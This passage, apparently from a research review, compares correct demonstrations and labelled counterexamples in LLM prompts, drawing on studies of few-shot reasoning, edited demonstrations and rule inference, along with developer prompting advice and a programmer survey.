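| Study | Failure | Checker | Baseline | Change | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and Das | Required word missing | Program | Two correct examples | GPT-4: 10.0% to 7.7% with one pair | Not reported |
| Akhond and colleagues | No valid invariant in 50 attempts | Proof tool | Correct examples only | GPT-4o: 24% to 29%; Mistral-large: 27% to 32% | Not separated by type |
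| Lim and colleagues | Input condition not enforced | Tests with bad inputs | Conditions stated in words | 48.7% to 15.0% | 1.6 points fewer correct programs |
| Li and colleagues | Constraint broken | Program | Reasoning without demonstrations | 41.8% to 50.7% | Not separated by type |
| *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* | User's wrong answer chosen | Program | No demonstrations | 50.2% to 42.1% with three candid corrections | Other wrong answers: 8.5% to 11.2% |
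| Sun and colleagues | Program insecure or not working | Attacks, with functional tests or a build check | Secure code in the project | Up 7.8 points (web), 35.4 points (C and C++) | Mostly the weakness already in the project |

Only the first two studies in the table put labelled wrong outputs in the prompt and compared them with correct examples. Gao and Das best isolate the effect of the counterexample. Their comparison with one correct sentence shows the effect of adding a failed sentence, and their comparison with two correct sentences roughly controls for length. Akhond and colleagues kept the same retrieved problems and added a wrong invariant with an explanation, so their result combines the effects of the error, the explanation and the extra text.

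The two studies had different results on whether counterexamples help, perhaps because their tasks differ. A model can find a missing word by comparing a sentence with the list it was given, and the correction is obvious. But it has to reason about every pass through a loop to see what is wrong with an invariant, and knowing that one invariant fails does little to narrow down the alternatives.

Neither study varied the fault in the counterexample. A useful control for the word task would be a counterexample that contains all five words but breaks another rule, such as a length limit. If it prevented omissions equally well, the benefit would come from showing any labelled failure. The off-topic explanations in Chia and colleagues' mathematics experiment suggest that this might be the case.

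## Tests on stronger models, and what developers advise

Most of the experiments with outputs labelled as wrong used models from GPT-4's generation or earlier, and much stronger models are now in use. If correct demonstrations no longer change what these stronger models do, adding a counterexample probably won't either. The evidence on correct demonstrations is newer and more plentiful, though much of it still comes from models released in 2024.

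### Problems the model can already solve

In 2025, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested whether worked solutions still helped models such as Qwen2.5 with mathematics. It compared seven ways of choosing eight solutions from the training questions of GSM8K and MATH. In most cases the models did no better than with a bare instruction to reason step by step, and sometimes they did worse. The best selection methods occasionally beat the bare instruction, by about 0.2 points. Solutions written by stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, generally worked better than ordinary ones but gave little or no gain over having none.

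The researchers then damaged the demonstrations in three ways:

- They replaced half of the words with "XXX".
- They shuffled all the words.
- They replaced every word with "XXX".

In most settings, these changes did not much lower the accuracy of the 7, 14 and 72 billion parameter Qwen2.5 models. The largest model did as well with half of the words masked as with the intact solutions, or slightly better. If a model is just as accurate when "XXX" replaces the arithmetic, it is not learning arithmetic from the demonstrations, and it would presumably learn little from a carefully broken solution either. Weaker or older models, including Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 2 7B, did gain from intact demonstrations.

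The researchers conclude that strong models largely ignore demonstrations, but one of their own results shows that equal accuracy doesn't mean a prompt had no effect. Llama 3.1 8B got 183 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems wrong without demonstrations and 182 wrong with eight, but only 91 of these problems were the same. The demonstrations fixed 92 errors and introduced 91 new ones, while accuracy stayed at about 86%. Some of this turnover may be arbitrary, since any change to a prompt can change the model's answer when it was close to giving a different one.

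#### When worked solutions lower the score

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* appeared in August 2026, but its three models date from 2024. Mathstral 7B specialises in mathematical reasoning, while Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are general models. The researchers compared solutions from the GSM8K training set with solutions that each model generated, keeping only those with the right final answer. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved. Each row with demonstrations shows the best result from using one to 16 of them.

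| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Solutions from the dataset | 74.2 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| The model's own solutions | 83.6 | 89.6 | 77.7 |
| The model's own solutions, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5 | 91.6 | 84.4 |

Mathstral scored almost 10 points lower with solutions from the dataset as demonstrations, even though choosing the best result favours the demonstrations. Qwen2.5 lost one point. Llama gained 13 points, but it gained slightly more from the phrase "Let's think step by step" without any demonstrations.

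The researchers describe a trade-off between guidance and distraction. A demonstration shows the model how to reason, but it also makes the model adapt to someone else's style and layout. Once the model can reason without help, only the distraction remains. Using the models' own solutions as demonstrations removed nearly all of Mathstral's loss, which supports this explanation. Someone writing a mixed prompt could similarly pair one of the model's own correct outputs with a broken version of it, to avoid introducing an unfamiliar style. The study did not test this, since all its demonstrations were correct.

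### Correct demonstrations that mislead

A demonstration can also do harm because it represents the wrong kind of input. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, tested this with film reviews. They edited some of the 32 reviews in a prompt to reverse their sentiment, then changed the labels to match. In their example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" is positive, and changing "can" to "can't" makes it negative. Every demonstration was therefore still correct. The models then had to classify ordinary, unedited reviews:

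| Edited reviews among the 32 | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| 16 | 94.7% | 96.9% |
| 24 | 88.2% | 94.9% |
| 28 | 72.9% | 88.6% |
| 32 | 56.9% | 66.0% |

Replacing reviews with irrelevant facts, such as "The sun rises in the east", caused only mild losses, so having fewer useful reviews in the prompt does not fully explain the problem. Larger models in the same families were much less affected. In the newer Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, the largest models' accuracy barely changed, but the smaller models still lost accuracy when most reviews were edited.

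Qiu and colleagues call their explanation contextual evidence shift. Let *P*<sub>0</sub> be the distribution of ordinary examples and *P*<sub>1</sub> the distribution of edited ones. If a share ρ of the demonstrations is edited, the prompt gives the model evidence from the mixture

$$P_\rho = (1-\rho)\,P_0 + \rho\,P_1$$

Both distributions follow the same rule for labels, but they differ in what the inputs look like. When most demonstrations contain a reversal such as "can't say … wonderful", the model may take reversal to be part of the task and apply it to ordinary reviews. They therefore separate the correctness of a demonstration from its usefulness:

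usefulness of a demonstration = (error rate without it) − (error rate with it)

A correct demonstration can have a negative value. However, accuracy alone does not confirm the explanation. Llama 2 7B would have scored close to 0% if it had consistently reversed the sentiment. Its score of 56.9% could mean that it reversed the sentiment of some reviews or that it was mostly guessing.

Each edited review is a near miss, shown without the original. Prompts split evenly between ordinary and edited reviews lowered the two models' scores by less than two points, which suggests that showing both sides of a contrast does little harm. The drop became large only when ordinary examples were scarce. A prompt writer who collects only awkward cases risks the same problem, even if every answer in the prompt is right.

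The best position for the edited reviews depended on the model. With 28 edited reviews, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% when they came last, next to the question, and 72.9% when their positions were random. Llama 3.1 8B was more sensitive to the start of the prompt, scoring 83.4% when 24 edited reviews came first and 97.1% when they came last.

#### Newer models and harder logic

Qiu and colleagues also tested deduction problems, with eight demonstrations that each included the reasoning. Here they edited a demonstration by adding distracting facts and shuffling the premises, while the reasoning and the answer stayed the same. The results for the newer models also show whether ordinary demonstrations still help:

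| Model | Medium: none | Medium: ordinary | Medium: edited | Hard: none | Hard: ordinary | Hard: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 4B | 65.5 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 61.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.2 | 91.5 | 90.8 | 87.3 | 85.9 | 84.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 83.8 | 86.9 | 85.2 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 89.0 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 82.0 | 87.1 | 86.6 |

Ordinary demonstrations raised accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, by nearly 20 points in one and by five for the larger Qwen model on hard problems. Demonstrations can therefore still help newer models, and the mathematics results do not apply to every task. Some of the gain may come from showing the expected form of the answer, which these scores do not separate from better reasoning. Even when all eight demonstrations contained distractions, accuracy was higher than with no demonstrations in six of the eight comparisons.

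### Rules the model cannot know

School mathematics is a poor test of what demonstrations can do for a strong model, because the model has already learned the rules of arithmetic and the demonstrations have little to add. They can add more when the task depends on a house format, such as a clinic's rule that each reminder ends with the room number, or a company's rule that reference numbers start with the year. However capable a model is, it has to get such rules from the prompt, either as instructions or by inferring them from examples.

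*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* contains a small test close to this case. Solutions in GSM8K end with four hash signs and the final number. In one condition, the demonstrations showed this ending but no instruction mentioned it. A program then looked for the hash signs in the model's output and counted the answer as invalid if it found none followed by a number. The share of invalid answers is a targeted failure rate for a formatting rule:

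| Demonstrations | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 96.5% | 87.3% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 82.4% | 35.7% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 39.9% | 10.0% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 16.1% | 2.4% |
| 16 | 0.7% | 4.6% | 1.0% |

With one demonstration, Qwen2.5 almost never used the format, probably because a single solution that ends in hash signs does not show whether that ending is required. With more correct examples, it gradually used the format more often. A counterexample might have helped sooner, for instance a solution ending in "The answer is 6", labelled as wrong because the hash signs are missing. But when the prompt included a written instruction about the format, even a single demonstration left no more than 1.7% of any model's answers invalid.

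When the researchers asked for the final answer separately, so that the format no longer mattered, Qwen2.5's average accuracy was 3.4 points lower with the instruction than without it, while Mathstral's was about one point higher. An instruction can therefore remove a formatting failure while making the reasoning slightly worse, and a counterexample might do the same.

This is still an imperfect model of a house rule, because the GSM8K format is public, so the models may have seen it in training, and no condition tested the instruction without demonstrations. But it shows that a model can solve problems well and still fail to follow an unstated convention in the examples. With one demonstration, Qwen2.5 scored 86.9% when the format did not count and 3.0% when it did.

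#### Inferring a rule from examples

In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied tasks in which a model must infer the rule from the demonstrations alone. Their nine datasets include puzzles with coloured grids, functions on lists of numbers and translation into invented languages. Each prompt gives pairs of inputs and outputs, then a new input. The 16 models in their main experiment either answered at once or wrote out their reasoning first.

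Answering at once was better by an average of 5.1 points, or about 20% in relative terms, which implies averages of roughly 30% and 25%. On the two datasets where Zheng and colleagues could vary the number of demonstrations, the gap grew as they added more. The result is surprising, since written reasoning usually helps with mathematics, so they looked for the cause in three further experiments:

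- They had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler became longer, which suggests that distance from the demonstrations does some of the harm.
- They moved the model's reasoning in front of the demonstrations, so that nothing came between the demonstrations and the answer. This recovered much of the loss, but answering at once was still better.
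- They tested separately whether models could infer a rule from examples and whether they could apply the right rule once they had it. Models were consistently worse at inferring rules.

The models also often gave a right answer after stating a wrong rule. On MiniSCAN, an invented language, they were right 16.65% of the time when they reasoned first, but they inferred the right rule and applied it correctly in only 5.32% of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model can pick up a pattern without being able to describe it, and that a mistaken description then interferes with its answer.

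Models trained to reason at length did not clearly do better. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8% on three of the datasets, compared with 28.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro answering directly, and the three reasoning models used about 12 times as many tokens overall as the others. Newer models have since overtaken all of these and may be much better at inferring rules, so the figures are weak evidence about models from late 2026.

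The most useful result for prompt writers is that models were better at applying a rule than at inferring it. Writers who know the rule should state it rather than leave the model to infer it from contrasting examples. The result also favours naming the broken rule beside a counterexample. None of the prompts contained wrong outputs, but the datasets would be well suited to testing their effect. Researchers could add labelled wrong outputs that distinguish the true rule from a likely misreading, then count how often the model still follows the misreading.

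### What developers tell their users

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the most direct advice on showing a model what to avoid. In its guides to Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic advises that when answers are too long, positive examples of concise writing tend to work better than negative examples or instructions about what not to do. For progress updates from Claude Opus 5, it also prefers positive examples to prohibitions. Anthropic gives no figures with any of these recommendations.

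The advice also concerns only length and tone, which have no clear boundary between right and wrong. It compares positive examples with negative ones, so it doesn't cover prompts that contain both. Even if a correct example works better than a counterexample, as it did for loop invariants, adding the counterexample to the correct example might still help.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* covers its current models and is undated, but it mentions Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November 2026. It describes examples as one of the most reliable ways to control an output's format, tone and structure, and recommends making them relevant, varied and clearly separated from the instructions. Variety is meant to keep the model from picking up unintended patterns, as happened with the edited film reviews.

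Anthropic recommends telling a model what to do rather than what not to do. For example, it would replace "Do not use markdown in your response" with a request for flowing paragraphs. It also suggests removing markdown, a simple notation for headings and lists, from the prompt itself, because the style of a prompt can influence the style of the answer. If that is right, a counterexample full of unwanted bullet points might encourage bullet points even if it is labeled as wrong.

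Anthropic does not follow this advice strictly in its own sample prompts. One uses capital letters to forbid numbered and bulleted lists. Another tells the model not to begin with phrases like "Here is" or "Based on", which is in effect a short list of counterexamples. For agents that handle money, Anthropic recommends a block of text with several rules that start with "never". It warns that the block guides the model but does not enforce anything, and says a person should approve each payment.

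Users can't turn thinking off in Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5, so they can't directly apply the finding that models infer rules better when they answer without thinking first. Anthropic suggests writing each example as a problem, a method and an answer, because worked examples also shape how the model thinks about similar problems. It does not report how much this helps.

#### Fewer examples for newer models

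Anthropic's advice on the number of examples has changed. An older page on *multishot prompting* recommended three to five and added that more examples meant better performance. In July 2026, *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* described examples of tool use as limiting the approaches that the newest models explore. It suggested instead designing tools so that their options show how to use them. For instance, a task list whose items can only be "pending", "in progress" or "completed" needs little further explanation.

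According to the same post, Anthropic cut more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its programming agent, for its newer models, including Claude Opus 5, and found no measurable decline on its coding evaluations. Anthropic removed rules and repeated instructions as well as examples, so the result does not show what the examples contributed. A general coding evaluation could also miss an increase in one particular failure, such as breaking a project's rule about comments.

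One of the changes replaced strict rules about comments with an instruction to write code that reads like the surrounding code. The existing code then serves as a set of examples. This should work well when that code is good, but Sun and colleagues found that coding agents also picked up security weaknesses from existing code. For the instruction files that users write for their own projects, Anthropic recommends leaving out what the model can find on its own and concentrating on project-specific pitfalls. Counterexamples showing those pitfalls are also the most likely to give a strong model new information.

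OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 Prompting Guide*, written for a model the company has since replaced, addresses the related problem of length. It recommends clear and concrete written limits, which are easier to check than a request for concision because a program can count words or sentences.

### What practitioners report

Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, took a different approach. They worked out which details were missing from prompts that failed, then asked programmers whether they normally include such details. The first part used four models, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and three sets of Python exercises:

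1. Each model attempted every exercise ten times, and the researchers kept the exercises it failed every time.
2. The model saw its failed code with the error messages and tried again, for up to five rounds.
3. If it succeeded, it used the failed code, the errors and the working code to write a better prompt.
4. The model ran the new prompt ten times. The prompt counted as a success if at least one of the resulting programs passed the tests.

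In 690 of the 986 cases where the models repaired their code, they also wrote a prompt that worked. As in LEAP, the models used their mistakes to work out what to write. One original prompt asked for a function that converts a decimal number to binary. The improved version added that negative numbers need a minus sign and that zero should return "0".

Midolo and colleagues derived ten guidelines from 627 improved prompts. The most common addition was detail about the algorithm, in 57% of prompts, followed by the format of inputs and outputs, in 44%. Examples of correct behaviour were added in 24%, often to cover unusual inputs such as empty lists. These percentages measure how often the models made each addition. Many prompts received several additions at once, so the percentages don't show which one helped. The models also had access to the test errors and the working code, which a programmer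 writing a first prompt does not have.

For the survey, the researchers sent about 70 invitations through their professional network and received 50 valid responses. Of the participants, 88% considered specifying the format of inputs and outputs useful. Only 48% said they added examples to at least a quarter of their prompts, although participants generally rated examples as useful. Midolo and colleagues suggest that programmers may not be aware of the technique. Programmers may instead know that examples help but find them too much work to write for a quick request.

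The survey records what a group of programmers remember doing and what they believe works. Nobody compared the results of prompts with and without examples, so the survey can't show whether the programmers' code improved. The sample is also small and comes from the researchers' own contacts, and 47 of the 50 participants had ten years of programming experience or less.

The survey contains even less about counterexamples, since none of the ten guidelines involves showing a wrong output. Participants could also name other techniques they used. They listed extra context, coding standards, testability and non-functional goals, but nobody mentioned showing the model a mistake. The practice may be rare among them, or they may just not think of it when a questionnaire asks how they improve their prompts.
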